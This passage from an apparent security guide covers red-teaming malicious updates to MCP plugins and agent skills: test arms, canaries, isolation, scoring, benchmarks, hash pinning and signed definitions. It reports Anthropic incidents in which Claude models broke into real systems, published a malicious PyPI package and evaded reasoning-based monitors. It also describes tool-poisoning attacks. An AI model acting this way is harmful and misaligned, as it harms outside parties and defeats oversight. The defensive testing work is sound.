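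The no-change arm matters because real tools' answers can vary without any update. *ProbeID* sent identical requests to tools three times and measured how far the answers differed. A weather server's air-quality reading changed from call to call, and so did the order of search results from a documentation server. After 24 hours, *ProbeID* found changes beyond this normal variation in 4 of 59 tools, three of them on the weather server. A monitor that compares answers could have flagged these changes even though nobody had attacked the tools.

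A benign control update should resemble the harmful one as closely as possible. For Meetings, the team could publish a version that adds one optional argument, as version 1.1 does, but uses it to set a reminder time and sends no data outside the calendar. If the client requires new approval for both versions, it is detecting schema changes and leaving the administrator to judge whether they are harmful. This is correct if the policy requires approval for every schema change, but if the policy allows harmless changes through, the approval prompt for the reminder version is a false alarm.

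Such changes are common in honest plugins. Liu and colleagues traced 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers and found that 54.6% of the tools in the earliest versions had been changed or removed by the latest. They sorted the changes into eleven kinds of edit to tools, arguments and descriptions, which a team can choose from when designing a simulated update. In one of their examples, a tool that searches for train tickets gains an argument for a minimum price. That change looks much like the forwarding address in Meetings.

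### Take harmless skill updates from DriftBench

Controls that a team writes itself may be too easy, because the team knows what its defences look for. DriftBench is an outside source of controls. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built it in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* to study how agent skills stop working when the software and services they rely on change. They use "drift" only for changes that break a skill, so their drifts are neither attacks nor harmless updates. The 880 before-and-after pairs consist of 174 generated drifts, 107 real drifts and 599 controls in which the skill keeps working.

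Fan and colleagues produced the generated drifts from 49 programming skills. A language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, proposed 422 candidate pairs, and a model from another developer, DeepSeek-R1, judged them independently. The researchers checked disputed cases against package registries and changelogs and reviewed the decisions. They collected the real drifts from live sources such as PyPI, npm and Docker Hub.

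The controls come in three types, and each has a use in a simulated update:

- In 49 identity pairs, nothing changes. They fit the no-change arm.
- In 300 formatting pairs, only the layout changes, for example the order of sections or the white space.
- In 250 semantic pairs, a real value changes without affecting what the skill does. A version number in a comment may change, or a web address may give way to another address for the same page.

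The semantic pairs are the hardest because a defence can't dismiss them as cosmetic. Such controls are needed because automated checks can produce many false positives. Fan and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 40% for checks that tested every address and version in a skill.

People then audited a random fifth of the collection, 176 pairs drawn from every type. They corrected 14 pairs, mostly in how a value was recorded or which line was cited as evidence, and changed no labels between "drift" and "no drift". Although they found no wrong labels among the 120 controls they audited, the true error rate for controls could still be as high as about 3%, or about 18 of the 599. A team that bases a finding on a handful of pairs should therefore read those pairs itself.

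The auditors also asked whether a changed skill would still work, not whether it was safe, so a security scanner that flags a new web address in a semantic pair may be correct. DriftBench also can't supply the reminder-time control for Meetings, because it covers programming skills and contains no MCP tool definitions.

The 281 drift pairs also provide a demanding test for false alarms. Each pair records an old value, such as the address of a service, and the new value that replaced it. Updating a skill from the old value to the new one is an honest repair, but it may look more suspicious than any formatting change because attackers alter addresses too. Fan and colleagues release the pairs under a licence that permits reuse with credit.

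### Keep the test harmless

Everything the altered plugin could take should be a canary. The canary meeting in the Meetings test has an invented title that appears nowhere else, invented attendees, and email addresses ending in `.test`. That suffix is reserved for testing, so no public mail server can use it. Using a different title for each run lets the team trace a late copy to the run it came from. Any credential the test needs should have the format of a real one but give no access to anything, because a monitor that searches for real formats would miss an obvious fake.

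The harmful step should likewise be a marker. Version 1.1 sends one email to the sink and does not delete, encrypt or spread anything. A scanner trained on known malware therefore has nothing familiar to detect. If such a scanner misses the update, the team should report that the miss is weak evidence of how it would handle real malicious code.

The network boundary needs the most care, as Anthropic's evaluations showed in 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew this. In one exercise,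 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems.

The circumstances were more dangerous than those of a calendar test, because the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards of the released versions. But the package harmed people outside the exercise, and a careless team could do the same with a test plugin. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

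In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew part of that explanation, judging that the models had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In August, Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first review had missed. These findings are Anthropic's own, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A team therefore can't rely on the model to notice when it has left the simulation, or on a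 later search of the logs to find every escape.

Before each run of the Meetings test, the team should try to open an outside web page, look up an outside domain name and send an email to an outside mailbox that it owns. It should do this from every machine and account involved, including the process that runs the plugin and the program that installs it. All three attempts should fail, but a message to the sink should arrive. The installer needs a separate check, because some installers download a package from a public registry when the private one lacks it. With a scripted planner, the test needs no outside connection. For a live model in the cloud, Anthropic advises allowing only the connection to the model's API and keeping the access keys outside the test environment. It also advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there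 is no internet access may be false.

Isolation can make the simulation less realistic, since the organisation's usual monitoring may not cover an isolated network. The team can install copies of the monitoring tools inside that network. To test staff at their normal desks, the team can use a few ordinary machines on which the plugin's process can reach only the sink.

The owner of the systems should sign a written authorisation before any of this work begins, and it should name the machines, accounts, plugin versions and dates. If the test touches another company's service, such as a hosted registry, that company has to agree as well.

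The authorisation should also state when the test must stop and who can stop it. For Meetings, the team would stop if the plugin tried to contact anything except the sink, if a real meeting appeared in the sink, or if version 1.1 reached a machine that was not on the list. An automatic monitor should alert a person and cut the connection without waiting for a response. It should watch actions and network traffic, because a model's stated reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

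During clean-up, the team removes both versions of Meetings from every machine, cache and registry, revokes the approvals, and deletes the canary meetings and the plugin's data folder. Deleting the package from the registry is not enough, because installed copies can keep running. Copies of postmark-mcp kept forwarding mail after the package was removed from npm. The team should compare the lists of machines that installed and removed Meetings, and leave the sink running for a few more days in case a forgotten copy is still sending.

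## Scoring the simulation, and benchmarks that include updates

Two teams can draw opposite conclusions from the same test log if they count different things. The table below defines eight measures, which use data from the test arms described earlier.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Noticed | Share of malicious updates that cause an alert, a refusal or an approval request that differs from the routine ones |
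| Blocked before harm | Share of malicious updates that a defence stops before the harmless marker appears |
| Harm completed | Share of malicious updates after which the marker appears, for example when canary data reaches the sink |
| Time to detection | Time from the release of the update to the first alert that a person or an automatic response receives |
| Agents exposed | Number of agents that load the harmful version before the organisation removes or disables it |
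| False alarms | Share of benign updates that cause an alert the organisation's policy does not call for |
| Approvals requested | Number of approval prompts per user per week in ordinary work |
| Ordinary task success | Share of normal tasks that the agent completes correctly with the defence on, next to the share with it off |

Noticing an update and blocking it are separate results. A network filter may stop Meetings from sending a copy of an entry without anyone learning that the plugin has changed, and a monitor may raise an alert after the copy has reached the sink. With a live model, the team calculates the shares over runs instead of updates.

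### A failed attack and a working defence

Suppose an organisation uses a second language model to inspect the arguments of every tool call. The team tests this inspector with 40 runs of Meetings 1.1 and a live agent, with these invented results:

- In 16 runs, the agent left the forwarding address blank, so the inspector had nothing to catch.
- In 10 runs, the inspector stopped the call.
- In 6 runs, the inspector raised an alert after the copy had reached the sink.
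- In 8 runs, the copy reached the sink and nobody received an alert.

The attack failed in 26 of the 40 runs (65%), but the inspector blocked it in only 10 (25%). The other 16 failures came from the agent's own choice of arguments, and another model might fill in the address every time. The team should therefore also report the share of harmful calls that the inspector blocked, which was 10 of 24 (42%).

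The scoring should also include ordinary task success, because an agent or a defence can stop harm simply by stopping work. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the security of agent skills, records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was reached in each run. A run is a joint success only if the agent completed the task and the attack failed. In 840 runs with altered skills or settings, the attack failed 701 times (83%), but only 548 runs (65%) were joint successes. In the other 153 runs where the attack failed, the agent also failed the task.

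GPT-6-Luna, one of the 14 models, never reached the attacker's goal in its 60 runs, but it completed only 19 of the 60 tasks, and only 20 when nothing had been altered. Scoring by failed attacks alone would rank it as the safest model in the study.

### Time to detection and agents exposed

The average time to detection is misleading if it leaves out the updates that nobody detected. Suppose a team releases five updates and watches each for a week. Staff detect three of them, after one, two and three hours, and miss the other two. The average detection time for those three is two hours. The median for all five is three hours, and the team should report it together with the number of misses.

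The number of exposed agents depends on how fast the update spreads and how fast someone notices it. If automatic updates deliver Meetings 1.1 to 30 agents an hour, an alert arrives after four hours, and removal takes another hour, then 150 agents load the harmful version. A test on five isolated machines can't directly measure how fast an update spreads, but the team can estimate it from the organisation's records of how quickly an ordinary plugin update reached its machines. The team should also estimate how many of the 150 agents would have called the changed tool, because loading the plugin does no harm in this example until the agent creates a meeting.

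### How many alarms are real

If a check catches 84 of 120 malicious updates (70%) and flags 18 of 120 benign ones (15%), 84 of its 102 alarms are real (82%). This share is so high only because the testers made half of the updates malicious.

In daily use, malicious updates are much rarer. If 1 update in 1,000 is malicious, then 100,000 updates include 100 malicious and 99,900 benign ones. The check catches 70 of the malicious updates and flags 14,985 of the benign ones, so a reviewer would have to work through about 215 alarms to find one attack. Nobody knows the true proportion of malicious updates, so a team should repeat the calculation with several values.

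Even if the check caught all 100 malicious updates, its false-alarm rate would still leave fewer than 1% of its alarms real. For half of its alarms to be real at the original catch rate, the check would have to flag no more than about 7 in 10,000 benign updates.

Published false-alarm rates are often higher than the invented 15%. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested a defence that treats every skill update as a new submission. It verifies the publisher, restricts the packages a skill may import and measures how much the instructions have changed in meaning. It caught 92.5% of malicious updates but also flagged 37% of benign ones, often because an honest developer had reorganised the text. If 1 update in 1,000 were malicious, about one alarm in 400 would be real. Scanners that examine a tool without comparing versions can raise just as many false alarms. In *MalTool* (2026),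 two such scanners typically flagged from 30% to over 50% of benign tools.

Staff who receive this many false alarms will look for ways to silence them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such suppressions accumulate and persist in detection-rule repositories. An exception added for a legitimate update could therefore still be in place when a malicious update arrives.

### What a run without misses proves

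A defence that catches the update in all 30 runs may still miss it fairly often. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of completing 30 runs without a miss. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance is 5%, which for 30 runs is 9.5%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1% would require about 300 runs without a miss.

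This calculation assumes the runs are independent. Thirty repeats of Meetings 1.1 with a scripted planner are close to a single test, because almost nothing varies between them. Runs with a live model do vary, but they still measure only how reliably the defence handles this one update. To estimate how often the defence would miss others, the team has to test more updates.

Zhang and colleagues faced this problem because 60 of their tasks are variations on 12 templates, five per template. They therefore resampled whole templates instead of single tasks when they calculated uncertainty. GPT-5.6-Sol clearly had a higher joint success rate on these tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 23 to 58 points.

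### Averages over different kinds of change

The 70% catch rate in the earlier example could come from a defence that catches every update of one kind and none of another. Suppose 84 of the 120 malicious updates changed a tool definition, the other 36 changed only the program behind a remote endpoint, and the check compares definitions. It would catch all 84 and none of the 36. If the team had tested 30 updates that changed definitions and 90 that changed only the remote program, the same check would have scored 25%.

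Neither average predicts how well the check would work against a real attacker, who can choose the kind of change. An attacker who doesn't change the definition will get past this check every time. The team should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of change it tested, and list the kinds that no defence covers.

Zhang and colleagues tested recovery after an incident in 77 faulty setups, using a rule that compared the hashes of stored and executed code with those of the approved versions. The rule detected a problem in 54 setups (70%), which were all the cases of four kinds of fault, such as replaced files or an old version still in memory. It missed the other 23 because their hashes were valid. In 18 of those, the agent ran a defective older version that was still permitted, and in 5 it used the wrong running copy of the correct code.

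### How published benchmarks stage an update

Many security benchmarks test a plugin that is harmful from the start. Datasets of malicious skills, such as *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), label individual skills, not updates. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes rug pulls among its 20 types of attack, but inserts the attack before the agent starts its task. The agent apparently never uses a harmless version first, so a defence that compares new versions with approved ones has no approved version to use.

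Two other MCP benchmarks report a separate result for rug pulls. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao et al., 2026) tested 17 types of attack, and *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) catalogued 31. The table compares their update cases with the closest match in SkillLifeBench, a study of replaced skill files.

| Source | Task | Models | Runs | Result | Transition from an approved version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
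| Yang and colleagues | A server behaves well at first, then tries to steal data | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Desktop; GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's platform; automatic choice in Cursor | 15 per client | The attack succeeded in 14, 11 and 14 runs | Partly: behaviour changes during a connection, without a new release |
| Guo and colleagues | A publisher alters a tool's description after installation | Not named | 10 | The attack succeeded in 8 runs | Unclear: they describe the attack but not how they staged it |
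| Zhang and colleagues | Someone replaces the stored code of an installed skill | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B and SmolLM3-3B | 231 before-and-after pairs | 161 pairs became harmful | Yes, but the change bypasses the normal update route |

None of the three studies sends a malicious release through a registry to a client that has recorded an approval, so they can't show how often an ordinary update process would let one through.

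### MCPSecBench: a server that changes during a connection

Yang and colleagues define a secure server formally. Whenever a tool *t* runs and returns a response, two conditions must hold. *Verified(t)* means that the tool is a trusted function with a valid signature, and the response must not break the safety limits that apply to the user's request. A rug pull adds a malicious modification, δ, to the tool and so breaks the first condition:

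t′ = t + δ ⇒ ¬Verified(t′)

The altered tool *t′* no longer counts as verified because the original's signature doesn't apply to it. A harmless bug fix would also leave the tool unverified, and Yang and colleagues include no benign updates for comparison.

Their simulation resembles a remote publisher changing the program behind an endpoint. *MCPShield* simulates a similar change but makes its timing less predictable: the server can switch at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. Both designs test whether a defence keeps monitoring after the first few calls, but not whether a client reacts to a new package or version number.

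The attack succeeded in 93% of runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor and in 73% on OpenAI's platform. With 15 runs per client, the 95% intervals are about 68% to 100% and 45% to 92%, respectively. All three clients were vulnerable to this attack, but there were too few runs to show that OpenAI's platform was safer. The test program handled the clients' permission prompts automatically, so the experiment did not test whether a person would have refused.

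Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two added defences. MCIP uses a second agent to judge tool calls, and FAN applies firewall rules to an agent's communications. The number of successful rug pulls out of 15 changed as follows:

| Client | No added defence | MCIP | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's platform | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Cursor | 14 | 15 | 10 |

No attack succeeded on Claude Desktop with either defence, but Yang and colleagues also counted refusals. Claude Desktop refused in all 15 runs with MCIP and in 9 of 15 with FAN. In the other 6 FAN runs, the attack neither succeeded nor met a refusal. Under the benchmark's rules, an attack that fails for an unrelated technical reason, such as a missing file, counts as an execution error. A team that reported only successful attacks would credit FAN with stopping six attacks that may have failed for other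 reasons.

Even a refusal doesn't prove that the agent noticed the update. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the user asks a weather tool for the forecast for README.md, and Claude declines because that is a file name, not a city. Its answer doesn't mention a change in the tool. For a different attack, the benchmark records a 93% refusal rate for Cursor, but Yang and colleagues explain that the attack failed because Cursor limits repeated tool calls within a turn. To avoid such errors, a red team should record why each attack failed and check the reason against the server's log.

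These results are dated because GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are older than most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, and the clients have also changed. The 93% and 73% success rates apply to those versions and shouldn't serve as estimates for a client in use today.

### MCPXKIT: ten runs and a combined score

Guo and colleagues describe a publisher who attracts users with a legitimate tool and later changes its description remotely to add harmful instructions. The attack succeeded in eight of ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 97% for its success rate. They don't name the model or explain how they staged the change, so readers can't tell whether the agent had used the harmless version first or compare the result with a newer model's. The 2025 result is best read as a demonstration that the attack can work.

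Guo and colleagues also combine success rate, risk level, lasting impact and difficulty into one score for each attack. The rug pull scores only 1.67, while the highest-scoring attack gets 10. Much of the gap exists because they classified the rug pull's effects as immediate. If they had classified them as lasting, the same formula would have given about 6.2. But whether the harm lasts depends on what the update does, and a malicious update can install a backdoor as easily as it can copy one email. A team that uses a combined score should also publish the separate measures, so that readers can see why a score is low.

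### SkillLifeBench: replaced, selected and executed versions

Zhang and colleagues built 388 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, the user's request and the agent's permissions stay the same, while the skill or its interface, output or version changes. Fourteen models attempted two smaller sets drawn from these scenarios, once with the change and once without it. The first set contains 89 tasks in which the agent has to handle harmful text that a tool returns. The second contains the 60 templated tasks, in which the agent can inspect, select and reload versions of a skill.

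Good results on the tasks with harmful tool answers didn't predict good results on the version and configuration tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reached 82.0% joint success on the first set, but 96.7% and 56.7% respectively on the second. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model which resists planted instructions will also manage changed skills well. The 60 version and configuration tasks start from a state the researchers prepared in advance, so they test how an agent handles a suspicious setup, not whether a defence detects a change when it happens.

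Even the best model on those tasks did little to prevent harm when the interface showed no warning. Twelve models also ran the full collection, which includes 19 cases where a skill's behaviour changed but its public description did not. GPT-5.6-Sol caused the specified harm in all 19, and in 93 of the 99 cases that compared versions of a skill. DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker model, caused harm in only 24 of those 99, but the counts alone don't show whether it was more careful or failed more often.

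The study of replaced files covers a full transition, in which the researchers installed 77 skills, replaced their code in storage and ran the same tasks with three small models. The replacement caused new harm in 161 of 231 comparisons (70%). When the system verified hashes before use, it excluded the replaced versions. The three models are much smaller than those most organisations would use for an agent, although model size matters less when the harm is in code that the model can't see.

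A further experiment tested real updates to OpenClaw, but in the opposite direction, from a flawed version to a repaired one. The old version of one skill included private version-control data in the packages it produced, and the new version left it out. In some runs, the system kept a reference to the old code, so the old version still ran while the system's records showed the new one as active and selected. This happened in 12 of 36 calls after an update, and 6 of the 12 caused harm. The packages contained the requested document whichever version ran, so task success didn't reveal the fault.

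The same fault could spoil a simulated update or its rollback, because the client may report one version of Meetings while running the other. The team should therefore record the hash of the code that runs at each call, as well as the version the client reports.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much such records help with recovery. They gave two Qwen models evidence from an incident, let each choose one repair and then ran another task. With ordinary logs and metadata, 76 of 154 tasks ended with useful work and no harm. When the evidence also included which code had run and which stored references pointed to it, the number rose to 101. A fixed rule that used the hashes and references without a model reached 100 and preserved slightly more useful work in setups that needed no repair.

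## Pinning a plugin to the approved version

A pin records the exact version or content that was approved, so that the client refuses or flags anything else. SkillLifeBench's hash check, which excluded replaced skill files, worked this way. Pins differ in what they record, and a pin does not catch a harmful change to anything it leaves out.

### What each kind of pin fixes

| Pin | What it fixes | What can still change |
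|---|---|---|
| Version number | The release that the client requests | The files under that number, if the registry lets publishers replace them; dependencies with floating versions; remote services |
| Lockfile | The version of each dependency, usually with a hash of its package | Code that the plugin downloads while it runs; remote services |
| Commit identifier | One snapshot of the source repository | Dependencies stored elsewhere; remote services |
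| Hash of every installed file | The exact content of the plugin on the machine | Files that the plugin creates or downloads later; remote services; outside web pages |
| Hash of the full tool definition | The name, description, input schema and every other field the server sends | The code behind the tool; the text of skills |
| Publisher's signature | Which key signed the content, and that nobody has altered it since | Anything the holder of the key signs next |

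An exact version number is the easiest pin to introduce. mcp-warden's *MCP security checklist* advises teams to launch servers with a full version number, never "latest". However, a version number reveals little about the server's tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP registry, compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers, but only by their descriptions, package identifiers and remote addresses, because the registry does not keep versions of tool definitions.

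A lockfile would protect the Expenses plugin from a harmful release of its rounding library if the installer uses the locked versions instead of selecting versions again. A hash of every installed file is stricter, but it covers only what is on the disk when someone computes it. Shen and colleagues describe servers that load their main code from an outside address at run time, so their behaviour can change without a new package. The hash also has to cover any code in the plugin's data folder, unless the defender stops the plugin from adding code there.

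Unlike the other pins, a signature lets a client that trusts the publisher's key accept the next release without asking for approval. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) points out that a signature proves who published the exact bytes, not what they do. A signature protects against an attacker who controls the publisher's registry account but lacks the signing key.

### Hashing a tool definition

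Suppose the Expenses server returns this definition for its currency tool:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Convert an amount to euros.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"amount": {"type": "number"}}
  }
}
```

The client can pin it in five steps.

1. **Put the definition in standard form.** The same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. The client sorts the field names and removes the spaces between fields, which gives one line:

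   `{"description":"Convert an amount to euros.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"type":"number"}},"type":"object"},"name":"convert_currency"}`

2. **Hash it.** A standard function such as SHA-256 turns this line into 64 characters. Changing "euros" to "dollars", or adding an argument, gives a completely different result.
3. **Store the hash with the approval.** The client also keeps the definition itself, because a hash can show that something changed but not what.
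4. **Compare before each use.** The client obtains the current definition, puts it in the same standard form, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.
5. **Refuse on a mismatch.** The client blocks the call and shows an administrator the old and new definitions. If the administrator approves, the new hash replaces the old one.

The same method works for a whole tool list if the client sorts the tools by name first. This also detects an added tool.

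Pinning detects changes only in the fields that are hashed. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends hashing each tool's description and schema when the client first lists the tools. This leaves out the display title and the annotations. Some clients use annotations, such as a label that marks a tool as read-only, to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

A personal learning project by jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, measured what such omissions cost. It tested 20 combinations of fields and standard forms on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones:

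| What the client hashes | Standard form | Harmful changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Sorted fields, text cleaned | 1 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Whole definition | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole definition | Sorted fields, internal references resolved | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Whole definition | The same, text cleaned | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

"Text cleaned" means the client removes invisible characters and extra spaces from the text before hashing. This prevented a false alarm about spacing but hid a harmful change made with invisible characters. The standard form should therefore leave the text inside fields unchanged. Sorting the fields and resolving internal references reduced false alarms without missing any harmful changes. The author chose all eleven changes, so the counts show which fields matter but can't predict a detection rate against real attackers.

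All 20 combinations missed the eighth harmful change, an edit to a document that the schema referred to at another web address. The edit changed neither the definition nor its hash. A client can refuse to pin any definition that depends on an outside document, or it can fetch the document and pin that as well.

The client also has to hash the definition as it arrives. The official software kit that jkelly-dev1 used discards fields it doesn't recognise, so a hash computed afterwards would miss changes to those fields.

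A client may not check tool definitions before each use, because the July 2026 edition of the MCP standard lets a server state how long a client may keep its tool list. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed a definition after the first approval and set a five-minute lifetime. A client that obeyed the lifetime would have made nine calls to the changed server before detecting the change. With a limit of one minute, the number fell to one. A client that fetched the list before every call made no calls to the changed server, but it requested the list twelve times instead of twice. A red team should test its client with a long lifetime, since a hostile server would set one.

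The security company Trail of Bits offers a working version of this defence, the free mcp-context-protector. It wraps an MCP server, pins the server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates. Like any pin, this one preserves whatever the user approved, so if the first definition already contained a harmful instruction, the hash will keep matching as long as that definition is unchanged.

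### ETDI: signed definitions and renewed consent

The client in the example above keeps its own record without the publisher's help. In June 2025, Bhatt and colleagues proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which involves both the client and the publisher. The publisher signs each tool definition, including its version number and the permissions the tool needs. Any change to the definition requires a new version with a new signature, and the user has to consent again.

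Their pseudo-code for the client runs as follows:

1. The client verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. It looks up the version that the user approved earlier.
3. If the version number is the same, it compares the hashes and asks the user again if the content differs.
4. If the number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version.
5. It stores the approved version, hash and permissions.

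A stricter client would refuse in step 3, because an honest publisher under ETDI would have raised the version number. If the number is lower than the approved one, the client in the pseudo-code logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy, but then stores the older version as approved. A developer who copied this without adding a rule against downgrades would let a server return to a version with a known flaw. A team testing an ETDI client should include this kind of downgrade in its tests.

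ETDI stops an attacker who lacks the publisher's private key, but a hostile publisher can sign a harmful definition. The user must still approve the new version, so the outcome depends on whether they recognise the harm.

If the publisher changes only the code on the server, there may be no request. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a tool's definition include a hash of its API contract, a document that describes the requests a service accepts and the responses it returns. But the publisher supplies this hash, and a program can follow the contract while doing something extra. Their wallpaper tool, for example, could start searching the user's documents without any change to its contract.

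A variant of ETDI uses OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to an account. An identity provider issues credentials tied to one version of a tool and to specific permissions, and it can revoke the credentials after a compromise. This limits what the tool can reach through the account, but it doesn't restrict a local program that can already read the user's files.

The evidence for ETDI is a security argument, example code and documentation. Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of attacks or false alarms, and no experiments with users. They acknowledge that signature checks take time, that publishers have to manage keys, and that consent requests need careful design. The scheme also needs wide adoption, whereas a client can start hashing definitions on its own.

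### Attested server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) applies signatures to servers instead of tools. A server publishes a short signed document that gives its identity, version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before any tool call, the client checks the signature against keys the organisation chose in advance, and checks that the key's owner may vouch for that class of data. The document can also list the web addresses where it is valid, so an impostor at another address can't reuse it.

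Even after a server is admitted, the client accepts only tools whose names are on the organisation's list for that server. If an update to Meetings added a tool for deleting calendars, the client would refuse it without needing to detect that the server's tools had changed. But a call to `create_event` would still go through if the update added a forwarding address to it, because the name is still on the list and the signed document contains no hash of the tool definitions or the code.

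Metere's scheme establishes which server the client is talking to when it connects. He explicitly leaves later changes in that server's tools to a separate monitor. The two work well together because a monitor needs a reliable identity under which to store each approved definition.

All 48 of the project's tests passed. In the adversarial ones, the client refused 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid documents, and it accepted two valid documents. While developing these tests, Metere found and fixed a weakness in how an earlier version tied documents to addresses. In a larger campaign, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names, and the client refused them all. This result adds little evidence, because a client that requires an exact match refuses every name that isn't on the list. The tests cover whether the client admits a tool, so they provide no evidence about malicious updates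 to tools already on the list.

The software comes from Metere's own company, Enclawed, and has two editions. The open edition only warns when a check fails, while the stricter edition blocks the connection. A red team has to know which edition it is testing, and should also know which servers publish the signed document. Google's Gmail server, the example that motivated the work, does not publish one, so the client relies on a locally signed connector and the list of tools.

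### How pins fail, and the tests that reveal it

The code editor Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server listed in a project's settings. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the approval only to the server's name. Anyone who could edit a shared project could later change the command behind that name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10.

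Charikov and colleagues, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The researchers tested that version and found that any change to an entry, even one added space, now triggers a new approval request. Users will therefore also get requests about changes that don't matter, and how much of a burden this is depends on the organisation's approval policy.

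To test for this failure, a team keeps the name of a server entry and makes a harmless change to one argument, for instance so that the server writes a marker to its own log. The client should ask for approval before it starts the server. A second test covers the program that the entry launches. If the settings call for the "latest" release of a package, a new release leaves the entry unchanged, so it doesn't trigger Cursor's fix. Only specifying an exact version or checking a file hash would help in that case.

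A related mistake is to store approvals under a server's self-reported name. When jkelly-dev1 connected a second server that reported the same name and offered an identical tool, the client treated it as approved. Storing the approval under the launch command from the client's own settings prevented this. A team can repeat the test with two harmless servers.

**A hash of the description alone.** mcp-scan, a scanner first released by Invariant Labs, was an early tool for detecting malicious updates. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* explains that the scanner hashes tools so that users can detect changes to tool descriptions. *MCP-Scan* (2025), an independent guide, likewise says that the scanner hashes each description at the first scan and compares it at later ones. This hash stays the same when Meetings 1.1 adds a forwarding address, because the edit is in the input schema. The comparison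 also happens only when a scan runs, which may be long after the agent has used the changed tool.

According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess*, the mcp-scan package now installs Snyk's Agent Scan. Snyk says this scanner searches for prompt injections, malware and other threats, but doesn't mention tool pinning in its guide. An organisation that adopted mcp-scan to pin its tools should therefore check whether they are still pinned.

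The team can check which fields the hash covers by testing three harmless versions of a tool, one that changes only the description, one that changes only the schema, and one that changes only the display title. If a version sets off an alarm, the hash covers the field that changed. These tests belong in a sandbox, because Snyk warns that a scan starts the local servers it finds.

Pinning the Expenses plugin by a hash of every file fixes the address of `submit_claim`, but not the program running at that address. To test this, the team can have its own remote server add a harmless marker to each answer while leaving the package and tool definition unchanged. No pin should detect this change, and the team records the remote code as unpinned. Catching it requires checks on behaviour. The team then changes the remote tool's description too. A client that hashes full definitions should refuse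 the next call, while one that hashes only files will allow it.

In September 2026 the security company AIR published Plugin4Shell, a flaw in which four coding agents did not check that the installed code matched the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a fix in which the agent identifies the code it has actually installed and aborts unless it matches the pin. AIR notes that a marketplace can't do this for the agent, because the check has to run on the user's machine.

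The vendors' responses differed. This was the position on 21 September 2026:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring the product |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says has no plugin pins of this kind. Moving removes the flaw but also the commit pin, so the organisation needs another way to control updates.

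A team can test a pin based on file hashes by adding a harmless comment to one file in its private registry's copy of Meetings and leaving the recorded hash unchanged. The client should abort and log the mismatch. The team should repeat the test for a first installation, a background update and a restart, because a client may check at only one of those points. For commit pins in the four agents above, the team should confirm that every machine runs a patched release. After each update, it can also compare the hashes of the installed files with those of its saved copy of the approved version. On an unpatched agent, this comparison can reveal a substitution, but possibly only after the new code has run.

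### Pins and security fixes

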